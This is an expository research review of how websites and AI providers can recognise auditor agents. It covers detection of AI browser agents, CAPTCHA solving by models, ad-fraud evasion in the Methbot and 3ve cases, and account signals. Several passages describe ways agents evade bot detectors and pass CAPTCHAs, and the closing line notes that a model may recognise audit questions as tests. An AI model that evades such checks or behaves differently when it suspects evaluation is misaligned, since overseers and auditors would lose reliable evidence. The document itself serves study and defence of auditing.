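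The agents also scrolled in jumps, while people scroll more smoothly. Skyvern and Manus tended to jump straight to the element they needed, which suggests that they had located it in the page's code. Atlas, Comet and Claude for Chrome moved down the page in short bursts, as expected of software that has to inspect a screenshot of each view. The amount of scrolling alone would not have identified every agent, because ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer than the students.

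The clearest difference was in mouse movement. An agent's pointer appeared directly at the spot it was about to click, whereas a student's pointer left a continuous trail across the page.

These habits come mostly from the software that passes an agent's commands to the browser, and much less from the model's reasoning. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, recorded 1,025 sessions of Claude operating Chrome through Playwright, a common automation tool. Their detectors caught every agent session even when the pointer followed movements recorded from real people, because Playwright did not generate the stream of small events that a physical mouse produces.

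Choudhary and colleagues also found that detectors that sort visitors only into humans and bots can mistake AI agents for people. Three of the four detectors they tested each labelled between 30% and 39% of agent sessions as human, while the fourth labelled them all as bots. Adding "agent" as a third category removed the errors. However, the human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents were doing ten other web tasks, so part of the difference between the two groups may come from the tasks. The results also apply only to agents that use Playwright or a very similar tool.

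### How far the scores carry over to a real site

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to assign each session to the students or to one of the seven agents. They measured it with the F1 score, which combines the share of sessions assigned to a class that belong there with the share of that class's sessions that the classifier finds. A perfect score is 1. The classifier scored 0.82 with browser fingerprints alone, 0.9994 with behaviour alone, and 1 with both.

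Browser fingerprints scored lower because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac. The classifier confused these agents with one another but not with the students, who had brought their own computers. An agent that runs in its user's browser, however, could easily share the user's fingerprint, so fingerprints may separate agents from people less well in practice than they did here.

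Behaviour had a different weakness because it depends on the task. When the researchers trained the classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, the behavioural score fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for booking a flight. The combined score stayed above 0.93, probably because the agents ran on the same few machines throughout, so a fingerprint learned during the shopping task still identified the agent during the flight booking. A site could not rely on this to detect an agent on a computer it had never seen.

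The test was also closed-world, so it included only agents the classifier had trained on. A real site receives visits from agents that nobody has recorded, and from many more kinds of people than undergraduates. The combined classifier made no mistakes on about 110 human sessions, but a classifier with a false-positive rate of almost 3% could do the same by chance. If one session in a thousand were an audit, a detector with that rate would flag about 27 real users for each auditor it caught.

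However, the combined classifier needed only about a minute of activity to reach its full accuracy, and a classifier using behaviour alone needed about three minutes. A site could therefore change what it shows partway through an audit.

Cloudflare's free commercial tools did much worse than the research classifier in tests by Wang and colleagues. They fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus. Cloudflare lists Manus in its directory of bots that identify themselves, so the tools probably recognised it from its declared identity. The tools also blocked some requests from the servers of Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, but those companies' agents still completed their tasks.

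All seven agents ran as their makers supplied them, and Wang and colleagues saw no sign that they were evading detection. Agents built to evade detection are harder to catch. Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* that publicly released detectors classified their agent's imitation of human behaviour as real. In their own benchmark, the agent escaped every check only when they had altered both its browser and its behaviour, and the timing between its actions remained a possible clue. The near-perfect scores therefore apply to agents that were not trying to hide, and an audited party could expect to miss some auditors that try to hide.

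### Telling which agent is visiting, and which model

An audited party might want to recognise one particular auditor's agent rather than agents in general. To test how well a site can tell agents apart, Kang and colleagues sent each of six agents through a series of seven pages 30 times and compared them with 30 volunteers and three conventional crawlers.

The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had almost the same handshakes and headers. The classifier never identified Google's Gemini from handshakes alone or headers alone. But the three agents used the mouse and keyboard differently, and the classifier identified the six agents and the volunteers with 100% accuracy from behaviour alone. Only AutoGen and Browser Use, which both read a page's underlying structure, clicked a button that stayed hidden until the pointer passed over it.

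The perfect score should be discounted somewhat. The behavioural data included which pages each visitor had reached, and four of the six agents skipped the last page in every run, so the classifier may partly have learned how the agents handled this particular list. All the volunteers used the researchers' laptop, so the network and header data for people describe a single machine. Detection was also weaker early in a visit, when the site had seen little behaviour; after three requests, the combined F1 score was only a little above 0.6.

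Products from the same company can also behave differently. The Claude agent in this study typed text one character at a time, while Claude for Chrome in *FP-Agent* normally pressed no keys. This makes it hard to know whether a detector has recognised the model or the software around it.

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) isolated the model's effect by running 14 models through the same *harness*, the program that shows a model the page and carries out its commands. The models answered questions using Wikipedia and looked for products on Amazon while a script recorded their clicks, key presses, scrolling and timing. Across the four sets of tasks, the average F1 score for identifying the model was between 0.73 and 0.79, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The 96% in the paper's summary is the score for the easiest model to identify, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite,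 on one set of tasks. The hardest combination of model and tasks scored 45%.

Timing was the most useful clue. Models differed in how long they paused before acting and in how much those pauses varied. Random delays between actions reduced the classifier's performance at first, but retraining it on sessions with delays largely reversed the drop. The classifier also needed a fair amount of activity, with an average score of 0.27 after ten recorded events, 0.56 after fifty and 0.72 after a hundred.

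The classifier did much worse on models that were not in its training data. The researchers left out one model at a time during training, then tested whether the classifier could distinguish that model's sessions from those of the models it was trained on. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a random session from the omitted model as more unfamiliar than a random session from a known one. Guessing gives 0.5, and most models scored somewhat above 0.6. GPT-5.4 reached 0.84 on one set of tasks, but Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was included in training, scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets.

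Changing the harness lowered scores even more. In a smaller test with six models, a classifier trained on one harness and tested on another scored between 0.10 and 0.21, about the same as guessing. Training on both harnesses brought the score back up to between 0.74 and 0.81. Training on Wikipedia and testing on Amazon, or the reverse, also lowered scores, to between 0.26 and 0.30 across the 14 models.

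A site owner would therefore have to collect examples on the site itself, using the same model and harness as the expected visitor. This is relatively inexpensive. Lugoloobi and colleagues gathered all their main data in about three days, paid $2,890 for access to the commercial models, and retrained the classifier in about three seconds. If an auditor publishes its agent's code and names the model, an audited party could run the same agent on its own site and learn what to look for. It would have much less information to use if the auditor kept these details private or changed them between audits.

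### What bot detection does to research on the web

Researchers who crawl thousands of sites to study privacy or security run into the same detectors, even though they are not auditing any particular company. Gundelach and colleagues measured how many sites such studies lose as a result. In February and March 2026 they loaded the home pages of 10,000 popular sites in Firefox and Chromium (the open-source browser on which Chrome is based), each with and without a visible window.

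About 15.2% of the sites refused headless Chromium, and about 7% refused each of the other three set-ups. Among the sites that responded to Chromium in both modes, 772 refused only the headless version and 14 refused only the visible one. The researchers then revisited sites that had refused only headless Chromium, with "HeadlessChrome" removed from the headers. Of the 784 sites that responded, 590 (75%) now let the browser in. Most of these sites had relied on the most obvious clue, the browser's name in its headers, and the remaining quarter used something else.

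Losing 15% of sites could distort a study's results because the losses were not random. Of the sites hosted with Cloudflare, 37% refused at least one set-up, as did 26% of those with Akamai, another large company that delivers and protects websites. The share was 16% or less at providers that do not switch on bot detection by default, and a site's popularity made little difference. Cloudflare accounts for about 40% of the network addresses behind the million most popular sites. If its customers differ from other sites in how much they track visitors, for example, a crawler-based estimate of tracking will be inaccurate. Gundelach and colleagues did not measure how much this would change any published result.

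Researchers may not notice that sites have blocked them. Of 110 sites on Akamai that blocked access, 103 returned a generic error page with nothing to connect it to bot detection, so a crawler's operator could easily blame a broken server. Gundelach and colleagues reviewed 81 papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 that had used automated browsers, and found that 83% did not mention blocking. Only 5% gave a figure for it, and almost half did not state whether the browser had run headless.

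The researchers recommend that future studies report their browser set-up, their blocking rate and the hosting companies of the sampled sites. An auditor covering a whole industry could do the same, so that readers can see whether the missing companies have something in common.

Gundelach and colleagues measured the blocking rates from a single German data centre, and a crawler on a home connection would probably be blocked less often. Their method counts only open refusals on home pages. They acknowledge that it misses sites that recognise the crawler and send it a degraded page with the normal success code.

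## CAPTCHAs: from puzzles to reputation scores

A site can test a visitor instead of inferring what it is from the traces it leaves. One such test is the CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart"). Sites usually put CAPTCHAs in front of features that bots abuse, such as sign-up forms.

### A test that only people could pass

In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own program the next day. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues used the poll to show why websites need a test that programs fail, and formally defined such a test.

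Under their definition, at least a share α of people must have a probability above β of passing the test. Anyone with a program that passes with a probability above η must also be able to use it to solve an AI problem that researchers agree is hard. They called this a win-win, because either the test keeps programs out or whoever breaks it has made progress in AI.

A test can work even if programs sometimes pass, because the site can repeat it. Suppose people solve a puzzle 90% of the time and programs 10%. If visitors must solve at least two of three puzzles, about 97% of people and 3% of programs get through. But repetition helps only while people are better at the puzzle than programs. Once programs are better, adding puzzles turns away a larger share of people than of programs.

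Von Ahn and colleagues also required the test's code to be public, so that its security could not depend on secret code or a secret database, but designers of later CAPTCHAs abandoned that rule.

### From distorted text to image grids

Early CAPTCHAs tested whether users could read distorted text. Yahoo, for example, showed a distorted word to anyone opening an e-mail account, because bots were signing up for thousands of accounts a minute. Advances in computer vision ended this approach, and by 2014 automated tools could read such text with more than 99% accuracy.

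That figure appears in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), in which Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues compared how well people and programs solved the types of CAPTCHA then in use. In their main study, 1,000 paid online workers solved ten CAPTCHAs each. Half knew the study was about CAPTCHAs, while the others thought they were testing an account creation form. The figures for programs come from earlier papers by other researchers.

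| Type | People: time | People: accuracy | Programs: time | Programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA image grid | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCaptcha image grid | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |

The comparison is rough, partly because the programs faced different puzzles from the workers, in some cases years earlier. For distorted text, the researchers also estimated people's accuracy from how often participants gave the same answer. Ignoring capitalization raises that range to 73–93%. Still, programs had clearly caught up with people by 2023.

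Image grids, which largely replaced distorted text, test whether the visitor can recognise everyday objects. In reCAPTCHA v2, Google's widely used CAPTCHA, some grids contain nine separate pictures, and the visitor picks those that show a given object, such as a bus. In some of these grids, a new picture replaces each one the visitor clicks. Other grids divide a single photograph into sixteen squares, and the visitor selects every square containing part of the object.

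Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, attacked these grids with an image-recognition model they had trained on about 14,000 labelled pictures. On Google's demonstration page, their bot passed all 100 runs when a VPN gave it a new network address each time. Earlier bots had solved 68% to 71%. But the bot could keep trying until it passed, and in its simplest form it needed an average of 19 puzzles per run.

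The researchers then made the bot look more human without changing its image recognition. Moving the pointer across the page along a curve, instead of clicking without any movement, cut the average to 8.4 puzzles. Adding cookies and browsing history from a real user cut it to 2.7. A person working under the same conditions needed 3.5, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of puzzles depended heavily on whether the visitor looked like an established user and much less on skill. It also depended on the network address. Without the VPN, the bot passed about 20 times and then got stuck, and the researchers gave up after nearly 200 puzzles.

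The experiments were small, and only one person took part in the human comparison. That person mostly received grids with replacement pictures, while the bot mostly received the other kinds. Google's system may therefore have treated the two differently even though both passed.

### The checkbox and the invisible score

Many people never see a reCAPTCHA grid. They tick a box labelled "I'm not a robot", and Google lets them through based on signals such as cookies, browsing history, cursor movements and the device. Google shows the grid to visitors it is unsure about. In the study by Searles and colleagues, 85% of participants needed only the click at the easiest setting and 71% at the strictest.

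reCAPTCHA v3 removes the box as well. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, describe how it watches behaviour in the background and gives the site's owner a score from 0.0 (very suspicious) to 1.0 (very likely human). The owner decides what score is good enough. Cloudflare's Turnstile also works mostly out of sight, by examining the browser and device.

A bot can pass this kind of test without solving a puzzle if it runs in a browser signed in to a trusted Google account. Some real people have too little history to earn a good score. Sites that do not want to lose these users often fall back on the image grid, so a bot that fails the invisible test may get a puzzle it can solve.

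### Proof-of-work

Proof-of-work systems require every visitor's browser to do a small amount of computation, rather than trying to tell people from programs. With a tool such as Anubis, the browser typically tries one number after another until the checksum of the site's challenge combined with that number begins with enough zeros. The browser has no faster way to find this number, but the site can check it with a single calculation.

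If the calculation takes one second, an auditor who opens 500 sessions needs about eight minutes of processor time, while a crawler that fetches a million pages and solves a fresh challenge for each needs more than eleven days. Proof-of-work is therefore aimed at bulk crawling, and Anubis, unsurprisingly, stopped none of the AI agents Fayolle and colleagues tested. A bot's operator can also send the calculations to a faster machine.

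### Where solving stands in 2026

Free software now passes reCAPTCHA's grids most of the time. Sivakorn and Gottlieb tested a bot that ran two small image models on an ordinary laptop, with no extra training. In a strict offline test, the models solved only 58% of the grids made of separate pictures and 43.5% of those made from a single photograph. But the bot passed 92.6% of 500 live sessions, because Google tolerates small mistakes and the bot could attempt up to 20 puzzles per session. Half the successful sessions took 57 seconds or less.

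A general-purpose model can do this with only written instructions. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 95.5% of the grids of separate pictures and 50.5% of the others. It was slow, averaging 38 seconds per puzzle on the first kind and 84 on the second, while a reCAPTCHA session expires after about two minutes. In a small live trial, every failure the researchers saw came from running out of time.

Results on less common puzzles are mixed. According to *CaptchaMind* (2026), the best agents had solved only about 40% of the puzzles in Open CaptchaWorld, a 2025 benchmark. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on ten types of puzzle, including sliders, jigsaws and clicking icons in order. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70%. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that two people solved 94.1% of puzzles across twenty types, while three commercial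 models solved between 49.4% and 69.2%. The researchers also trained a small open model on such puzzles, raising its score from 11.4% to 71.7%. Before training, the model often failed because it rarely pressed the submit button.

Strong models still fail at some puzzles. *DarKnight* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 solved fewer than half of a set of heavily defended CAPTCHAs from the dark web, and that most general-purpose open models scored between 22% and 46%. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, discusses a transcript published by Anthropic in which one of its most powerful models kept switching its choice of the odd shape out until the challenge expired. This is a single case, but it fits the other evidence that agents struggle with unfamiliar puzzles.

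Inventing new puzzles may not help a site for long. In *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, Salman and Bicakci (2026) paired a fast image classifier with a slower general model and trained the classifier on the general model's answers. The classifier usually learned a new kind of object after one or two puzzles. When the researchers altered the images to fool the classifier, its accuracy fell from 83% to zero. The general model could still read the altered images, and training on its labels brought the classifier back to 65%.

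Checking how a visitor solves the puzzle separates people from agents better than checking the answer, at least for now. On eight of their puzzle types, Song and colleagues also required a believable record of actions, such as a continuous drag instead of a jump. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88% to 23.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 71.3% to 45%. The researchers wrote these rules themselves, so the results do not show how well a commercial service would detect agents. Agent developers could also train their models to move the pointer more naturally.

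### Paid solvers and the cost to people

Bot operators were paying people to solve CAPTCHAs long before AI could solve them. The bot forwards the puzzle to a solving service, sometimes called a CAPTCHA farm, where a low-paid worker solves it and sends back the answer. A human has solved the puzzle, as the test requires, but that human is not the visitor. A better puzzle can't prevent this as long as people can still solve it.

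CAPTCHAs are a considerable burden on ordinary users. *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) estimated that people had spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA v2 over 512 billion sessions, time worth $6.1 billion in wages. That is only about six seconds per session, but some people give up altogether. In a follow-up to the 2023 comparison of people and programs, 174 of 574 paid participants (30%) left before finishing. Those who were creating accounts were more than twice as likely to leave as those who knew they were there to solve CAPTCHAs. Boredom and low pay probably contributed, so a single CAPTCHA is unlikely to drive away 30% of a website's visitors.

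Older people take longer to solve CAPTCHAs, by about 0.09 seconds per year of age. Disabled people can fare much worse. Von Ahn and colleagues already noted that colour-blind people might fail a test that relied on colour, and their definition of a CAPTCHA allows this because it requires only a share α of people to pass. Blind people need an audio version, which took an average of 28.4 seconds in an earlier study, compared with 9.8 seconds for distorted text. Programs learned to solve audio CAPTCHAs too, and Plesner and colleagues report that reCAPTCHA therefore limits how many a user may solve.

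### What a new audit account lacks

As puzzles stopped separating people from programs, sites came to rely more on a visitor's history, device and reputation. This is bad for auditors, who often open new accounts in clean browsers so that earlier sessions don't affect the results. Sivakorn and Gottlieb also used a new browser for every session, with no Google account or browsing history, and reCAPTCHA consistently gave them puzzles. An auditor agent might solve every puzzle and still look nothing like someone who has been a customer for ten years.

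A poor reputation is only weak evidence of an audit, because new users and people who delete their cookies also have little history. But it can distort an audit's findings even if the company isn't looking for auditors. If the company treats new and established users differently, an audit that uses only new accounts will show only how it treats new users. Auditors could borrow real people's browsing histories, as Plesner and colleagues did, but this raises privacy problems and means the results may be personalised to the lender.

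The comparison between CAPTCHAs and audit recognition has limits, however. With a visible CAPTCHA, visitors know they are being tested and find out whether they passed. The bots described above relied on this, retrying until they got through. A strict CAPTCHA also annoys real customers, so the site has a reason to keep it easy.

Audit recognition can happen without the visitor noticing, which makes it much more like reCAPTCHA v3 than like a puzzle. reCAPTCHA v3 sends a score to the site's owner, and the visitor sees neither the score nor the threshold. Owners normally restrict visitors with low scores or demand another check, but they could also use the score to choose which version of a page to show. An auditor who received a different version from the one real users see would have no reason to try again.

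Before an audit, auditors can check whether the browser they plan to use looks suspicious by installing reCAPTCHA v3 on their own website and visiting it with that browser. A low score would show that it does, but a high score would be less informative because the audited party may use a different service or rely on its own records of the account.

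## Ad fraud: fake audiences and the code that measures them

Advertisers pay to reach people, so fraudsters can make money by passing off programs as people. They face much the same problem as an undercover auditor. Court records from two large cases show what the fraudsters imitated and how investigators caught them.

### Selling and counting an ad

When someone opens a web page with room for an ad, the site's owner, called the publisher, offers the space through a supply-side platform. This platform runs an auction in which demand-side platforms bid on behalf of advertisers, and the auction ends within milliseconds, before the page appears. The winning ad then loads, which counts as one *impression*. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018) in the two fraud cases, advertisers commonly pay a lump sum, publishers earn money based on impressions or clicks, and the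 companies in between charge fees.

If the visitor was a program, the advertiser has paid for an ad that no person saw. Real publishers also lose income when a fraudster sells ad space in their name. The companies between advertiser and publisher may collect the same fee on a fake view as on a real one, unless someone detects the fraud.

Advertisers therefore hire verification firms such as DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science (IAS) and HUMAN Security (formerly White Ops). In *pre-bid* detection, a platform can check the visitor's network address and User-Agent against a firm's lists of known bots before it bids. In *post-serve* detection, a script that came with the ad or the page reports on the browser and its behaviour after the ad has loaded. The firm analyses these reports, often across many sites, and removes bots from the count.

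### General and sophisticated invalid traffic

*Invalid traffic* is the ad industry's term for views and clicks that do not come from genuine human interest. The Media Rating Council, which sets ad measurement standards and accredits firms that meet them, avoids the word "fraud" because it implies intent. A harmless crawler that archives web pages also generates ad views, though no person sees the ads.

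The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of invalid traffic. *General* invalid traffic is traffic a firm can find with lists and routine checks, such as visits from known data-centre addresses or from crawlers that identify themselves. *Sophisticated* invalid traffic can be found only with advanced analysis, evidence from several sources or human investigation. It includes bots that pose as people, infected home computers and pages falsely labelled as part of a well-known site. Accredited firms must remove general invalid traffic, but the Council only encourages them to look for the sophisticated kind.

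The Council's examples of sophisticated invalid traffic include automated browsing by monitoring and testing software. An auditor agent that poses as a customer on pages with ads therefore produces invalid traffic, and a verification firm may flag it even if the site's owner is not looking for auditors.

Firms often wait before removing sophisticated bots from the count, so that the bots' operators cannot work out how the firms detected them. The Council is wary of pre-bid blocking for the same reason. A blocked bot's operator learns immediately that the bot failed and can try variations until one gets through, much as bots retry a CAPTCHA.

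### Methbot

From September 2014, Aleksandr Zhukov and several associates ran an advertising network that claimed to place ads on publishers' sites. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, it instead loaded them on nearly blank pages on more than 1,900 rented servers, where nobody saw them. The group made the pages appear to belong to more than 5,000 real web domains. Its software simulated mouse movements, scrolling, clicks and video viewing, and appeared to be signed in to social networks. The group also leased more than 650,000 network addresses and falsified their registrations to make them look like home connections across American cities.

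The group also studied the verification firms. In August 2015, Zhukov planned to research several firms' filters. In October 2016, he found that one firm's software did not flag the traffic as fraudulent, and on 10 December he offered a potential partner traffic that could pass several firms' filters. Ten days later, White Ops published a report exposing the operation, which it called Methbot.

White Ops first noticed Methbot in September 2015, when it was still small, and tracked it until its volume jumped in October 2016, according to AdExchanger, a trade publication. Digiday's *The fraud fighter* describes that jump as a spike in bot traffic at several of the firm's video clients. Krebs on Security (2016) found another clue in the registrations of two IP addresses, which supposedly belonged to the rival internet providers AT&T and Comcast but listed the same Gmail contact. Someone who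 looked up only one address could have taken the odd contact for a clerical error.

White Ops multiplied the number of impressions it thought Methbot could produce by an average price of $13 per thousand, and estimated that Methbot earned $2.6 million to $5.2 million a day. The group's records for one day in October 2016 show $56,000 from 16 million impressions, or $3.50 per thousand. Prosecutors put advertisers' total losses at more than $7 million, which Methbot would have earned in three days at White Ops' lower estimate. Prosecutors may have counted only what they could prove, but the group's records also suggest that White Ops' estimate was far too high. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a jury convicted Zhukov in 2021, and the court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

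### 3ve

While assessing the damage from Methbot, Google and White Ops noticed what looked like a minor bot on infected home computers. By 2017 it was producing billions of bid requests (offers of ad space) a day. They named it 3ve, pronounced "Eve", because it consisted of three connected operations. Google and White Ops' *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018) puts its peak at between 3 billion and 12 billion requests a day, depending on whether the count covers requests reaching a single buying platform or those across the whole supply chain. Many of these requests never led to a sale, but prosecutors found that one part of 3ve had earned more than $29 million between January 2016 and May 2017.

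The most advanced part ran hidden browsers on about 700,000 infected computers at a time. Because the computers were on home connections, their traffic would have passed any check for data-centre addresses.

3ve's operators also tried to recognise auditors. When investigators first ran the malicious software on their own machines, it did nothing, because it checked for security tools before starting. It also accepted instructions only on computers in certain places and with certain internet providers. Over about four months, the operators checked 9.7 million addresses to see whether security firms had already linked them to ad fraud. The group's leader, Sergey Ovsyannikov, warned others not to send traffic from flagged computers to platforms that relied on those firms.

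A blocklist would have interrupted 3ve only briefly, since about a third of the infected computers' addresses changed every four weeks. Google and White Ops instead observed the operation for months while its operators believed they were unnoticed. They pooled evidence with security researchers and 15 other large companies, including advertising platforms, antivirus firms and internet providers. A coordinated takedown then cut 3ve's bid requests to almost zero within 18 hours. Ovsyannikov and an associate later pleaded guilty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Kazakh Cybercriminals Plead Guilty in Global Digital Advertising Fraud*.

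Some of the best evidence of fraud came from checking who was selling the ad space. Publishers can post a file called ads.txt that lists the companies allowed to sell their space. In early 2018, more than 80% of 3ve's bid requests came from sellers missing from the relevant publisher's list. A platform that checked the lists could have rejected those requests without examining the visitor, but this check would not have caught the rest.

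### Satisfying the script

A verification script runs in the visitor's browser, and in these cases the browser belonged to the fraudster, who could study the script and control the information it received from the browser. In slides on rya.nc, a White Ops researcher describes the approach as building "enough of a browser to make verification vendors happy". 3ve sometimes stopped White Ops' script from loading.

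Satisfying or blocking the script did not save either operation. Jason Shaw, who headed the fraud lab at IAS, called Methbot low-tech and argued that its interference with measuring scripts had backfired. IAS had a commercial reason to deny that Methbot had fooled it, but the argument is plausible because a missing report can arouse suspicion. A script is a poor safeguard on its own, but it is more useful to a firm that can compare the script's reports with records the fraudster does not control, such as publishers' ads.txt files.

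When an auditor agent visits a website, the site's detection scripts run on the auditor's machine, so the auditor can see what they collect, though not what the site's server does with it. If the auditor instead installs measuring code on the audited party's machines, the audited party has the fraudster's advantage of controlling the machines that run the code, so the auditor needs another record to check the results against.

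### What many sessions show together

Pooled data can expose a bot even if each of its visits looks normal. Suppose a website has 2,000 new visitors a day, and about 20 of them share a certain combination of browser details. One more visitor with that combination would not stand out. But if an auditor opens 100 sessions with it in a day, the count rises to about 120. Chance usually moves the count by only four or five, so the site can be almost certain that something has changed, although it cannot tell which of the 120 are ordinary visitors.

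If the auditor opens only ten sessions, the count rises to 30. That is unusual, but a site that tracks hundreds of combinations would get several such counts every day by chance.

Fraudsters cannot stay this small, because each fake view earns very little. Methbot made about a third of a cent per impression, so it needed millions of them. An audit can produce useful results with far fewer sessions. For example, Morosini and colleagues used 826 accounts on X. An auditor who varies the set-up and spreads the sessions over several weeks should be harder to find this way than a large ad fraud. An auditor who runs the same test thousands of times loses much of that advantage.

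The two cases show that pooling can work, but not how often it does, because nobody can count the operations that investigators never found. Pooling was also slow. Methbot ran for more than two years, and 3ve ran for nearly three, partly because its separate parts looked like unrelated operations.

### How far fraudsters resemble auditors

Fraudsters and auditor agents both have to look like ordinary people to a company that sees a great many of them, but fraudsters have the easier job in most other respects. They can use strangers' infected computers, which an honest auditor cannot. They also learn from their payments and from firms' blocklists whether a disguise works, while an auditor who receives a falsified page may never find out. A fraudster whose traffic is detected half the time still gets paid for the rest, but an auditor who is recognised half the time gets misleading results.

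Fraudsters may also face less determined opponents than auditors do. An advertising platform that misses a fake view can still earn its fee, but an audited party with something to hide has good reason to look for auditors. Fraudsters' success in passing filters is therefore an optimistic guide to how well auditors would do, though auditors have the advantage of being able to work on a much smaller scale.

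### Ads for bots that gave their names

The operators of Methbot and 3ve took great trouble to make their bots look human. In March 2025, the analytics company Adalytics reported that ads also went to *declared* bots, which openly identify themselves. *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* used more than seven years of records from three crawlers: HTTP Archive, which archives web pages and has been on the industry's list of known bots since 2013; the security scanner URLScan; and a crawler from a company that Adalytics did not name. None was built to commit fraud. Because every visit in the records came from a bot, Adalytics knew that any label of "human" was wrong.

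Thousands of brands had ads in the records. Some of the US Navy's ads reached declared bots in Google's data centres even though the ads' code referred to DoubleVerify's bot-avoidance service. A tool that IAS supplies to publishers labelled declared bots as human in 17% of page views and other bots as human in 77%. It sometimes labelled the same page view as both human and bot.

DoubleVerify's *Response to Adalytics’ March 28 GIVT Report* called the study inaccurate and misleading. It mainly argued that advertisers do not pay for every ad that loads, because DoubleVerify removes bots from the bill afterwards. The company checked several examples supplied by the Wall Street Journal and found that it had correctly identified and removed them. The Media Rating Council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) also objected that the standard requires filtering after an ad loads,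 not before. It added that a verification firm can warn a platform about a bot, but the platform decides whether to serve the ad. Adalytics had acknowledged this in its own caveats.

The number of examples is weak evidence against DoubleVerify's claim that its pre-bid service filters out 99% of general invalid traffic. According to Cyberbia's *DoubleVerify Highlights 86% Increase in Invalid Traffic Driven by AI Crawlers*, the firm was seeing more than 2 billion such ad requests a month by late 2024. Missing 1% of them would let through more than 20 million a month, so Adalytics could have found millions of examples even if the claim were true. The results for IAS are more damaging because they give an error rate, at least for one sample. They also concern the label itself, so neither later filtering nor a platform's decision to serve the ad explains them. AdExchanger reported that IAS also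 disputed the study, and the Council noted that it had not accredited the publisher tool.

It is still unclear whether advertisers paid for these views. Adalytics wrote that some clients' invoices suggested they had. DoubleVerify sued Adalytics, and in April 2026 a federal judge allowed its defamation and false-advertising claims to go ahead. In *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*, the law professor Tushnet (2026) writes that DoubleVerify alleges at least 62 of the study's 115 screenshots of ads attributed to its customers had no apparent connection to the company. Tushnet also reports Adalytics's response that DoubleVerify does not dispute the central finding that ads reached bots. The judge had to accept DoubleVerify's allegations as true at this stage, so the ruling does not settle who is right (MediaPost, *DoubleVerify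 Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*).

On the day the study appeared, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025) published a letter asking the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether verification firms had promised real-time filtering they did not deliver. The Council said IAS would submit its pre-bid detection for an audit during 2025. Ad fraud has continued. In May 2026, HUMAN Security's *HUMAN’s Satori Researchers Identify and Disrupt Multi-Layered Ad Fraud and Malvertising Scheme* (2026) described an operation that used 455 malicious Android apps.

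### Who pays the verifier

Verification firms have customers besides advertisers. HUMAN sells its pre-bid product mainly to advertising platforms, and IAS and DoubleVerify also sell tools to publishers, who may lose income when a tool flags their visitors. Flagging too many visitors could upset these customers straight away, but advertisers will be upset about too few flags only if they find out.

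This is a reason for concern, but the evidence does not show that it makes firms careless. IAS's errors could have come from weak effort or an ordinary technical fault, and giving one page view two contradictory labels looks more like a fault. Commercial incentives can also encourage firms to find fraud and exaggerate it. White Ops gained wide publicity from Methbot, helped by an estimate of losses that now looks much too high. Adalytics competes with DoubleVerify and can win clients by exposing its rival's failures.

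Advertisers have trouble judging how well fraud detection works because firms keep their methods secret. According to the trade publication PPC Land, firms disclose sophisticated invalid traffic only as a total for each campaign, so that fraudsters cannot work out which visits were detected. Detection depends on this secrecy, but outsiders cannot tell whether a firm is quietly watching a bot or has missed it, so poor detection can go unnoticed.

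Advertisers can still make some checks, and Google and White Ops suggest looking at the click rate on ads. If a new filter reports less fraud but the click rate does not fall, the filter probably isn't working. In a stronger test, someone independent of the verifier would send bots past it and compare its labels with the advertisers' invoices. Adalytics had the bots for such a test but only some of the invoices.

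## What an AI provider can see: accounts, traffic and questions

A website can judge a one-time visitor by little more than their browser and a few minutes of behaviour. An AI provider receives the full text of every question and usually has an account that links each question to the customer's earlier activity.

### What an account adds

| What the provider holds | What could point to an auditor | Who else it fits |
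|---|---|---|
| Account age | The account opened just before the test questions began | Any new customer |
| Payment details | A university's card, or one card behind many accounts | Academics, families, small firms |
| Phone number | A run of consecutive numbers | A company that bought phones for its staff |
| Linked accounts | Many accounts on one device or network | Households, schools |
| Past conversations | No history apart from the tested topic | People who signed up for one purpose |
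| Timing | Sessions at even intervals, day and night | Businesses that automate their work |
| Text of the questions | The same wording with one detail changed | Developers testing their own products |

A provider won't have all of this for every customer. Someone who uses a model through another company's app, for example, may appear only as part of that company's traffic. Auditors can avoid some of these signals by using older accounts or personal cards, but they still have to send their questions, which the provider can see and the target model may recognise as a test.

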